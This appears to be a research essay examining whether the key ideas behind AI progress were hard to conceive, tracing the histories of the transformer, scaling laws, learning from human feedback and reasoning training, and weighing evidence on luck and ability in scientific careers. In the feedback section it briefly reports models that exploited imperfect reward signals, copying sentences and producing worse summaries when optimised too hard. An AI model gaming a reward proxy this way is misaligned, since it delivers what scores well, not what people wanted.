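Neither experiment covers the most important change since 2023. Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1, an early model of this kind, with GPT-4o, which answers directly. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 10 times as much pretraining to match o1 on three sets of science and mathematics questions.

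A summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page calls this as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. That is true if the transformer's gain was 7.2, but not if it was 352. The figure of 10 also leaves out the extra computation a reasoning model uses to answer each question. Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well, so the gain on other tasks could be much smaller.

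Like the transformer, reasoning training probably works better at larger scales, since a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from. Tillman notes that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, although nobody has measured how the gain changes with computation. Millidge describes reasoning training as partly a success for data, since pretraining had to make models good enough to solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning could start. Reasoning training looks like another large idea, but it would have achieved little a few years earlier.

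Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI companies often discover gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and very occasionally about 10x (quoted in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*). About thirteen gains of 1.2x multiply to 10x. A company that finds more than thirteen small improvements for every large one would therefore get more of its progress from the small ones than from the large ones, assuming the gains combine without much overlap. Amodei doesn't say how many of each companies find, which would be among the most useful facts for this dispute.

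### Ideas that save no computation

Estimates of the overall rate of progress differ so much partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level on a broad index of capabilities with the least training computation so far. Ho and colleagues' figure of about 3 times a year measures only loss. A developer catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't reveal how to build a better model.

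Compute-equivalent gain can also understate the value of work that saves no computation. FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of the transformer, performs about the same arithmetic but moves less data inside the chip. It made some training runs about three times as fast, yet its compute-equivalent gain is close to 1. Other innovations prevent large training runs from breaking down, or let a model handle longer documents. Patel and Han think that the main contribution of model research since 2019 was to make larger amounts of computation usable, and that their figure of 3.7 leaves out most of that contribution.

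This omission is serious because extra computation improved performance more than better algorithms did. The computation used for training grew about a millionfold over the period in which Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. They attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to the growth in computation. Much of that growth came from more spending and better chips, but engineers also had to keep the chips busy. Byrnes describes a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips and finds that the figure has dropped to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then work out how to get back to 60%. An outsider would see more computation and the same algorithms, and would miss the engineers' work.

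The measure also treats the field's best-known ideas unevenly. The transformer gets most of the credit. Kaplan's scaling laws count only as the source of a mistake that Chinchilla corrected, although they also gave companies a reason to expect that larger models would be worth the money. RLHF made models more useful, but it is not counted because it did not reduce the computation needed for pretraining.

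## How were the transformer, scaling laws and learning from feedback found?

The second step of the argument claims that insights take a different ability from incremental work, so it depends on how the insights were found. Measuring saved computation can show what an idea was worth, but not how someone came to have it. The original papers record what their authors tried, and some authors have since described how the work went.

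### The transformer

By 2014, researchers could translate with a pair of neural networks. An encoder read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into a list of numbers, which was the same length for every sentence. A decoder then wrote the translation from that list. Kyunghyun Cho and others had found that translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the list's fixed length caused this.

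Their remedy was to keep a separate list, h_j, for every source word j. Before producing word i of the translation, the decoder computes a weight α_ij for each source word, with the weights adding up to 1, and works from the weighted average:

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

In this mechanism, called attention, the network learns how to set the weights during ordinary training, so nobody has to mark which English word goes with which French one.

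Bahdanau and his co-authors trained the old design and the new one, which added attention, on the same English and French text, once with sentences of up to 30 words and once with up to 50. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches a human one. With the 50-word limit, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. Even with the 30-word limit, the new design scored 21.5, higher than the old design trained with the 50-word limit. More training raised the new design's score to 28.5. Moses, an established system with many separately tuned parts, still scored higher, at 33.3, but its lead disappeared on sentences without rare words.

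In 2013 Alex Graves had built a network that generates handwriting and lines up its output with the input text in a way similar to attention, but its focus could only move forward. Translation also requires moving backward, because word order can differ between languages. For example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" in French.

The new design still relied on recurrent networks, which read a sentence in order, as an LSTM does. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, did without recurrence on a narrower task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their network matches related words in the two sentences, such as "cannot sleep" and "awake", compares them and adds up the results, ignoring word order. It answered 86.3% of the test questions correctly,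 the same as the best earlier network, and had about a ninth as many adjustable values. Adding attention within each sentence, an idea from another 2016 paper, raised this to 86.8%. The network failed on some questions that depend on word order, such as whether the horses or the dog pull the carriage.

Jakob Uszkoreit of Google was one of the four people behind that network. A footnote in the transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), credits him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, which relates the words of a passage to one another directly. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Uszkoreit traced the work back to something his group had realised two years before the paper came out. Noam Shazeer says in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he heard colleagues in the hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention,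 answered "Heck yeah!" and joined them.

In the transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. How well one word's query matches another word's key determines how much of the other word's value it receives. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into the tables Q, K and V, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and d_k is the length of a key. Long keys can produce very large numbers, which the team suspected make the training signal almost vanish, so they divided by √d_k to keep the numbers smaller.

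The motive for using self-attention was largely practical, because it can process all the words at once. Shazeer told The Batch that moving data around a chip takes far longer than arithmetic, so hardware sits mostly idle unless it can process a lot of data at once. He also said he wasted much of his first few years in deep learning on methods that were too inefficient to work.

Much of the remaining effort was trial and error. According to the footnote, Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants", and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on new software that greatly improved the results and sped up the research. The paper includes ablations on English-to-German translation, some of which appear below.

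| Change to the standard transformer | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| One attention calculation per layer rather than eight in parallel | 24.9 |
| 32 in parallel | 25.4 |
| Learned word positions rather than fixed ones | 25.7 |
| No dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) | 24.6 |
| Two layers rather than six | 23.7 |
| Feed-forward layers twice as wide | 26.2 |

Running several attention calculations in parallel was one of Shazeer's contributions, and removing it lowered the score by about one point. Removing dropout, a standard technique from 2014, lowered it slightly more. The design also took its residual connections, layer normalisation and optimiser from papers published in the previous few years. None of the ablations puts recurrence back, so they measure only the tuning around the central idea.

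The decision to remove recurrence completely seems to have come partly from similar experiments. At a panel reported by NVIDIA, Llion Jones, another of the eight inventors, said they had been throwing away parts of the model "just to see how much worse it would get", but it started getting better. The paper's title came from their realisation that attention was the most important part.

Other groups came close to the transformer. ByteNet, from DeepMind, and ConvS2S, which Facebook researchers released a month before the transformer, had also dropped recurrence to process words in parallel. They used convolution, which combines neighbouring words, so connecting two words takes more operations the further apart they are. The standard transformer scored 27.3 on the main English-to-German translation test with about a third of the computation that ConvS2S needed to score 25.2. A larger transformer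 scored 28.4, two points above the best earlier result, which came from several ConvS2S models combined.

The transformer's value for translation was clear at once, but its wider value took about another year to become clear. Google's announcement, *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), described the design as particularly well suited to language understanding. In 2018 OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT showed that a transformer trained once on a large body of text could then learn many other tasks with little extra training. Gomez told the NVIDIA panel that the team had wanted from "day zero" to build a model for every type of data. Hindsight may have coloured that memory, but the 2017 paper does announce plans to try images, audio and video. Shazeer said the success of training a model once and reusing it had been a pleasant surprise.

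### Scaling laws

Researchers had long known that more data usually helps, and some had tried to predict by how much. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs fitted curves to the errors of classifiers trained on small datasets, so they could estimate how well the classifiers would do with larger datasets without training on them.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu applied this approach to modern neural networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They tested translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and found that error followed a power law in all four. No theory explained the exponents, but the team wrote that such laws could guide the design of computing systems and underscored the importance of continued scaling.

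More than two years later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported that a language model's loss falls as a power law with its size, the amount of training text and the computation used in training. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When computation C was used efficiently, loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), so ten times the computation cut loss by about 11%. The network's proportions, such as its width relative to its depth, mattered little over a wide range.

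Kaplan and colleagues took the new step of asking how best to divide a fixed computing budget between network size and text. They recommended using larger networks and stopping training well before the networks had learned all they could. Answering the question took many training runs that varied one quantity at a time, a task about as well specified as research gets. Deciding that the question deserved so many runs was a different kind of contribution, and Baidu's results had made that decision easier.

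Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had asked the same question. In September 2019, four months before OpenAI, they released a formula for error in terms of both model size and dataset size. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which develops the same line of work, compares the field to attempts at flight before anyone understood lift. OpenAI had more computation to test the curves with and, more unusually, a plan to act on them. In May 2020 it published GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and the improvement persuaded other companies to build very large models too.

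OpenAI later used such a curve to forecast a single expensive run. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models, some with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Here L is the loss, c is the part that no amount of training removes, and b is negative. The company made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, and it matched the final loss closely. But the curve was only reliable because engineers had first built training methods that behaved in the same way at every scale. An extrapolation from badly tuned small models could have missed by a long way.

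Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made the Chinchilla correction after training more than 400 models to find a better balance between network size and amount of training text. They tested this balance by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion adjustable values, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which used about the same computation but was four times as large and trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for each adjustable value, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

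Hoffmann's team attributed part of Kaplan's error to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. The rate normally shrinks towards the end of a run, and that last phase lowers the loss considerably. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through, before the rate had shrunk. This made short runs look worse than if they had been planned as short runs. Small budgets therefore seemed to need more text than they did, so the need for text seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it really did.

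This explanation was at best incomplete. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result, then removed the discrepancy by changing three other things. They counted the computation in the network's final layer, which is a large share of the total only in small networks. They shortened the warm-up period at the start of training, which had taken up too much of the small runs. They also tuned the optimiser separately for each network size. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run was not essential. So the field's best-known empirical law contained a costly mistake for two years, and careful counting and tuning were enough to find it.

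### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula for one. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone addressed this in 2009 with TAMER, in which a person watches a program play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict those signals. A few years later, Riad Akrour and colleagues had people compare two behaviours instead of scoring one, and learned a reward from the comparisons. Their method worked on small problems and relied on features the researchers chose by hand.

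In June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied comparisons to deep neural networks. People picked the better of two video clips, each a second or two long, and a network called the reward model learned to predict their choices. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards it predicts for two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

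e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. People kept comparing new clips while the program practised.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. People made about 900 comparisons in under an hour, and from these a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a reward for by hand. The researchers wrote that they followed Akrour's basic approach and that their main contribution was scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning, so by their own account the conceptual step was small.

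It took several more years to make this work well for language. In 2019 OpenAI tried it on GPT-2, but the models trained to summarise articles mostly copied sentences from them, because the people comparing summaries tended to reward copying. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and worked much more closely with the people making the comparisons. People preferred their model's summaries to those of a model about ten times its size that had learned only by imitation. The team also found that when training pushed too hard for a high predicted reward, the summaries got worse, because the reward model only approximated what people wanted.

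InstructGPT followed in March 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to the kinds of requests its customers made, and to rank the model's own answers to such requests. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion adjustable values to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The main difficulties were collecting good comparisons and having a language model good enough to be worth correcting.

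Anthropic had been training assistants on human preferences since 2021. In the same month as InstructGPT, DeepMind published a model that had learned from human preferences to support its answers with quotations. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT. Its release in November 2022, more than five years after Christiano's paper, brought the results to the wider public.

### Reasoning by reinforcement learning

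The basic method for training a network by reward dates from 1992. By 2016, Google had used reinforcement learning on its translation system, rewarding text that resembled a human translation. Teaching reasoning by reward required a model that could write out its reasoning. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved many more problems when their prompts included worked examples.

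Soon afterwards, Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned this into a training loop called STaR. The model writes out a solution to each problem, the program keeps only those that end in the right answer, and the model trains on them before trying again. This is already a simple form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training helped, but the model had only 6 billion adjustable values and wrote short solutions.

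Several groups then tried more complicated methods. In 2023 OpenAI published about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions, which it had used to train a model that could spot mistaken steps. Others combined language models with tree search, the technique behind AlphaGo. Both approaches made sense because a single grade at the end of a long solution gives little information about which step went wrong.

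OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. The company said o1's results improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. It did not publish the method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work was insight and how much was trial and error.

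In January 2025 two Chinese companies published theirs on the same day. DeepSeek took the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and, for an experimental model called R1-Zero, skipped the usual stage of imitating human examples. For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions, and simple rules checked the answers and the format. If solution i scored r_i, its training signal was

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

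Training made solutions with a positive A_i more likely and the rest less likely. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its solutions grew longer without anyone asking for that. They were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added curated examples and further training to make R1. Kimi k1.5, from Moonshot AI, reached 77.5% with a similar approach. Moonshot used neither tree search nor a model to grade individual steps, and DeepSeek listed both among its unsuccessful attempts.

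The simplest version of an old idea had worked, provided the starting model was good enough. DeepSeek tested this by running similar training on a model with 32 billion adjustable values, about a twentieth of V3's size, which reached only 47%. The two models also had different pretraining, so this one comparison can't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests why the same idea had looked less impressive in 2022.

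DeepSeek and Moonshot already knew from o1 that a large gain was possible, so their discoveries were not fully independent. But DeepSeek had described its group-scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1, and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of competition problems from about 47% to 52%. Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of 2024.

### New ideas or new data?

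Having so many predecessors might suggest that the ideas themselves did not matter much, and Freethink argues something close to this. It claims that the mechanisms behind the big breakthroughs existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough came when researchers could train models on a new source of data at scale. AlexNet used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images; transformers used the text of the web; RLHF used human judgements; and reasoning models used verifiers such as calculators and compilers.

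The transformer fits this account poorly at first. Vaswani and colleagues trained it to translate English into French using text from the same public collection, released for a 2014 competition, that Bahdanau and colleagues had used. The score on that competition's test rose from 28.5 to 41.8 between the two papers. The comparison is loose because the later team used more of the text and much more computation, but the gain did not come from a new source of data. Learning from web text did not require the transformer either. ELMo, an LSTM system from early 2018, had already shown that pretraining on a large body of plain text helped with many language tasks. The transformer reduced the computation needed to learn from text that was already available.

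Freethink offers a counterexample from later research. A team spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network, a state-space model, in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as a transformer on the same data. The essay infers that a dataset limits what any design can learn from it. That may be true, and it suggests that the field could eventually have managed without the transformer. But the large estimated gain over LSTMs suggests that the choice of design was important in 2017, even though a rival design caught up after years of further research.

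Scaling laws aren't on Freethink's list, and they are hard to add because they brought in no new kind of data. Kaplan and colleagues even favoured larger networks over more text. The Chinchilla correction did send companies looking for more text, but that text wasn't the source of the idea.

Human feedback is the strongest evidence for the datasets view, since RLHF can't work without people's judgements and better comparisons accounted for much of the progress between 2019 and 2022. But Freethink dates the method to InstructGPT, which leaves out the five years researchers spent working out how to use such data. They also had to decide to collect the comparisons, rather than finding them ready-made, and they needed the reward model to train a program through a lot of practice from a small number of comparisons.

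For reasoning models, the data came well before the breakthrough. Compilers and answer keys are old, and researchers had published large sets of mathematics problems with answers by 2021. STaR used such answers in 2022. The new elements in 2024 were a stronger pretrained model and enough computation to let it practise. Freethink can reply that this was the first use of verifiers "at scale", but then scale explains much of the breakthrough. AlexNet raises the same difficulty. It entered the annual ImageNet competition in the competition's third year and cut the winning error rate from about 26% to about 15% on essentially the same images.

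The datasets view is more convincing about when advances happened than about what was new in them. An old method can suddenly become valuable when there is enough data, computation or pretraining to support it, as happened most clearly with RLHF and reasoning. But in all four histories, someone also had to change the method. These changes were often modest and usually came after other people had taken most of the preceding steps, though that doesn't settle whether they were easy to think of.

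### How long each idea took

The date when an idea's value became clear is partly a matter of judgement. The last column shows the time from the first publication of the new element to the result that led many other groups to adopt it.

| Idea | Nearest predecessor | New element | Years until its value was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention without recurrence for comparing two sentences (Parikh and colleagues, 2016) | A complete translation model built on self-attention | None for translation; about 1 for language in general (GPT and BERT, 2018) |
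| Scaling laws | Power laws for error in four fields (Hestness and colleagues, 2017) | A rule for dividing a computing budget between network size and text | Less than 1 (GPT-3, 2020), though the rule needed correcting in 2022 |
| Learning from human feedback | Rewards learned from comparisons on small problems (Akrour and colleagues, 2012) | A neural reward model that needs few comparisons | About 5 (InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022) |
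| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | Training on solutions that reach the right answer (STaR, 2022) | Long solutions and much more reinforcement learning on a stronger model | None after o1 (2024); about 2.5 after STaR |

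## Are the most valuable ideas also the hardest to think of?

The four histories involved a lot of trial and error, and several rival groups came close to the same results. This is some evidence against the second step of the argument, which holds that insights take a different ability from incremental work. The best ideas are much more valuable than the rest, which is part of why that step is appealing, but this doesn't mean they are much harder to think of. A winning lottery ticket, for example, is worth far more than the others but is no harder to buy.

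In this section, an idea's difficulty means how unlikely a competent researcher would be to think of it. An idea that is easy to think of can still be hard to make work or to recognise as worth the effort.

### A thousand ideas

Suppose a field has 1,000 possible ideas, whose values follow a Pareto distribution, and an AI can produce the easiest 900. If difficulty is unrelated to value, the AI captures on average 90% of the total value and nine of the ten best ideas. If harder ideas are always more valuable, the AI misses the 100 most valuable ideas, which by the Pareto formula hold 46% of the total value at α = 1.5 and 73% at α = 1.16.

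| How difficulty relates to value | Value captured, α = 1.5 | Value captured, α = 1.16 | Top ten ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 90% | 90% | 9 on average |
| Half of the 100 most valuable ideas are among the 100 hardest | 74% | 62% | 5 on average |
| Same order | 54% | 27% | None |

The same AI could therefore be worth almost as much as the whole field or only about a quarter as much. Luck also matters more as the tail gets heavier. Even if difficulty is unrelated to value, the AI has a one in ten chance of missing the single best idea, which holds 39% of the value at α = 1.16. If it misses that idea, it captures about 55% of the total rather than 94%.

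The example also assumes that ideas can be ranked by difficulty in the same order for everyone. People and AI systems may find different ideas hard, and history can only show which ones were hard for people.

### Other sources of value

An idea can become more valuable long after someone has thought of it. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM really doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, the transformer has become much more valuable since 2017, though that doesn't change how hard it was to think of. Training on solutions that reach the right answer helped a little in 2022 and a lot in 2024, mainly because the models had improved.

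Later work by other people also adds to an idea's value. Learning from human comparisons needed five more years of work before it produced ChatGPT. Luck also affects which of several reasonable ideas turns out best. ConvS2S replaced recurrence with convolution and the transformer replaced it with attention, but attention wasn't obviously harder to think of.

### Luck and ability in scientific careers

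In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate luck from ability by studying the careers of 2,887 physicists who had each published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they called the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire.

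Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. But Sinatra and colleagues found the same pattern after shuffling the citations among each person's papers, so it came from how many papers people wrote at each stage. They also found no gradual rise in citations before the most-cited paper. If big ideas required skills that build up over a career, the most-cited paper should have come later in each person's sequence of papers.

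Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found the same rule in other creative fields, such as film and music. The rule also holds in every sample in *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) except the one that lines up academics' careers by the year they received tenure.

Random timing doesn't mean that everyone has the same chance of a big success. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which all physicists draw their papers from the same distribution, and it failed. Physicists whose other papers did well also tended to have better top papers, and the model could not reproduce this relationship. They therefore proposed that

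impact = Q × p

where Q is fixed for each scientist and p is drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. They call p luck, and they take Q to be the scientist's ability to make the most of a project.

The variance of the natural logarithm was 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, so Q accounts for about 18% of the variation in impact between papers. By these figures, a paper at the 99.9th percentile has about 27 times as many citations as a typical one. On average, p contributes a factor of about 15 and Q a factor of about 1.8. Such a paper's author would typically be at about the 91st percentile for Q, a level that about one physicist in eleven reaches or exceeds.

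A higher Q still makes a large difference over a career. Sinatra and colleagues calculated that a physicist with a Q of about 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. With the same number of papers, a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect a top paper with 250 citations. Doubling the number of papers would raise either citation count by only a little over a fifth.

The variable p covers everything that varies between one scientist's papers, which could include how hard the idea was, so it would be a mistake to treat it as pure luck. A physicist who had one extremely difficult idea in a lifetime would appear to have had one very high p. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) also shows that a person's best works tend to come close together, perhaps because a good direction lasts for several papers. Independent draws of p would not produce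 this clustering.

But another of Sinatra and colleagues' results is evidence against a strong link between an idea's value and its difficulty. When they divided each paper's citations by its author's Q, the distributions for all the physicists fell on roughly the same curve. If only the ablest physicists could reach the most valuable ideas, their distribution should have had a longer upper tail than the others'. The main weakness of this evidence is that everyone in the sample had lasted 20 years in physics, so we can't infer from it how a person or AI with far less ability would do.

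### Is Q really ability?

Sinatra and colleagues found that Q identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or number of papers did. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, objected that the correlation between Q and winning the prize was only 0.19, and suggested that a high Q reflects a talent for marketing. But because laureates are rare, even a correlation this low can reflect a large difference in Q. If 1% of a sample had won the prize, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that their average Q was nearly two standard deviations above everyone else's.

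A more serious objection comes from Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*. They proved that a model with no personal differences at all can produce exactly the same careers as the Q model. In their version, everyone starts equal, and the expected impact of a new paper is a weighted average of the starting value and the person's own record so far (on a logarithmic scale). The weight on the record is

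n / (n + c)

where n is the number of papers written so far and c is the variance of log p divided by that of log Q. With Sinatra and colleagues' values, c is about 4.4, so the record gets half the weight by the fourth or fifth paper. A lucky start then keeps paying off. No statistical test on these careers can tell the two models apart.

Other evidence suggests that this sort of feedback is real. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite a study of a European grant competition in which applicants who scored just above the funding threshold later won about twice as much grant money as those just below it. They think personal differences play some part too. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) uses a version of random citation copying, the process Redner described, and gets results similar to the Q model's.

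Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate a lasting personal factor from momentum after a success, using data on about 14,000 programmers. They measured the impact of a programmer's work by how many other software packages came to depend on it, and checked whether works further apart in a career were less similar in impact. The effect of momentum should fade with that distance, so similarity that persists suggests a lasting personal factor. In their main analysis, the lasting part was about a fifth of the total, but other reasonable choices of method gave 35% or even 100%.

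This method can't rule out the feedback model either, because in that model the advantage from a lucky start never fades, so the method would count it as part of the lasting factor. Ibrahim and Zaki call the factor positional advantage, a mixture of skill, visibility and standing on the platform. So the career data are consistent with ability mattering, but they don't measure how much it matters.

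### Simultaneous discovery

Some of the most valuable ideas in science, such as calculus and natural selection, occurred to more than one person at about the same time, which suggests that they weren't extremely hard to think of. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas included both in a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, someone will put them together.

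Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently. Many seem to have only one author because the other researchers stopped when they saw the result in print. Merton still believed in genius, but he thought a genius was someone who could do the work of many other scientists, rather than someone with ideas nobody else could have. Lord Kelvin, for example, found that other people had independently made at least 32 of his discoveries, but it took about 30 scientists to make them.

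The weakness of this evidence is that a very hard idea can still have two discoverers. Suppose 1,000 researchers are working on a problem, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the answer. Each will almost certainly fail, but there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds and a 26% chance that at least two do. About 70% of these multiple discoveries would have exactly two discoverers. Similarly, Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries and found that 179 of them, or 68%, had exactly two. Derek de Solla Price made much the same comparison in the 1960s.

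Simultaneous discovery shows that an idea did not depend on one particular person, but not that an ordinary researcher would have thought of it. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and neither was an ordinary mathematician.

### Twenty graduate students

A commenter on *Brains and backprop*, a LessWrong post from early 2018, imagined giving smart graduate students from 1990 a large budget and all the technology of 2017 except AI. The commenter thought it plausible that 20 good ones could come close to the 2017 state of the art within three years, both in learning from labelled examples and in reinforcement learning. The commenter appears to be Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons.

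He put the chance higher, at more than 50%, if the students could ask one yes-or-no question a month, such as whether to explore a particular approach. He also said he had independently come up with the algorithms behind AlphaGo Zero (a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games) and GANs (in which one network makes fake data and another tries to spot it). He took this as evidence that the ideas were natural and not very hard. He thought the main difficulty was the number of small things to work out.

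This example depends heavily on the monthly question. The students must think of an approach before they can ask about it, so the answers supply judgement about which ideas to pursue rather than the ideas themselves. That judgement may have been the scarce ability. According to the post, it is hard in deep learning because a good algorithm may not work at all if its settings are slightly wrong or it has too little computation.

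Christiano also gave the students a good starting point. Neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's values, were already well known by the late 1980s, and he was less willing to bet on students without them. His comment came before GPT and BERT had shown what transformers could do for language in general. It is an informed guess about progress from 1990 to 2017, some of which he helped make.

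### The easy ideas may be gone

Even if the best ideas of the past were easy to think of, the best remaining ones may not be. Researchers pursue valuable ideas when they notice them, so the ideas that remain tend to be either hard to think of or not very valuable.

The example of 1,000 ideas shows how this happens. Suppose difficulty and value start out unrelated, and people have already used the 100 most valuable of the 900 easy ideas. On average, the 11 best ideas left are then all hard. The AI could capture about 82% of the remaining value at α = 1.5 and 70% at α = 1.16, but it would find none of those 11. The share it could capture falls further as people use more of the easy ideas.

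In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence that research productivity is falling. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and they found rising effort and falling productivity in every area they examined. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher is less than an eighteenth as productive.

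Whether this means ideas are harder to find depends partly on the measure. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of proportional growth as the benchmark. An early doubling added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a recent one adds billions. In absolute terms, each researcher contributes far more than before.

The extra effort may also go into something other than thinking of ideas. *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares research to a car that burns more fuel without going faster, which could mean that the road is steeper or that the engine is wearing out. Similarly, ideas could face more obstacles on the way to becoming products, or scientific institutions could be wasting money. The post's author admits that an earlier essay showed only that something was getting harder, not what it was.

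Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) suggests why finding ideas might get harder. Inventors have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. They can respond by studying for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working in teams. In American patent records, the average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields.

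Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge worked in larger teams and were more specialised, but they were no older than inventors elsewhere when they made their first invention. Benjamin Jones argues that people avoid fields that require much more study for the same reward, so inventors in fields with more knowledge specialise more instead of studying longer.

This burden may be much lighter for AI. Each new human researcher starts with almost no knowledge of the field, while a language model learns from a large part of the literature in pretraining, and developers can then copy the trained model. The remaining ideas could therefore be easier for AI than for people if they are hard mainly because they require knowledge from many specialities, but wide reading may not help much if they require an unusual way of thinking.

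More computation and better models can make an old, simple method worth using for the first time, as they did with reasoning training. A fast-growing field may therefore keep getting new easy ideas as it uses up the old ones.

### Hindsight

Many of AI's main ideas look simple when explained today, but that is weak evidence that they were easy to think of. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of a little-known historical conflict. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those he hadn't told, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

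A short idea can also be hard to find. A case-sensitive password of six letters and digits takes a second to type, but there are about 57 billion possible passwords. "Remove the recurrence and keep the attention" is a short instruction, but a researcher in 2016 could have tried many others just as short. The ones that failed are mostly missing from histories of the field, so the successful one looks more obvious than it was.

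Hindsight can't explain everything, though. Nobody could have produced near misses such as ConvS2S and Rosenfeld's scaling formula by looking back.

### How to tell the cases apart

The evidence fits a loose connection between an idea's value and its difficulty better than it fits either extreme in the table. Ability probably improves a researcher's chances of success, but the largest successes also seem to need favourable circumstances that have little to do with how hard the idea was to think of. Nobody has measured the connection directly for AI research.

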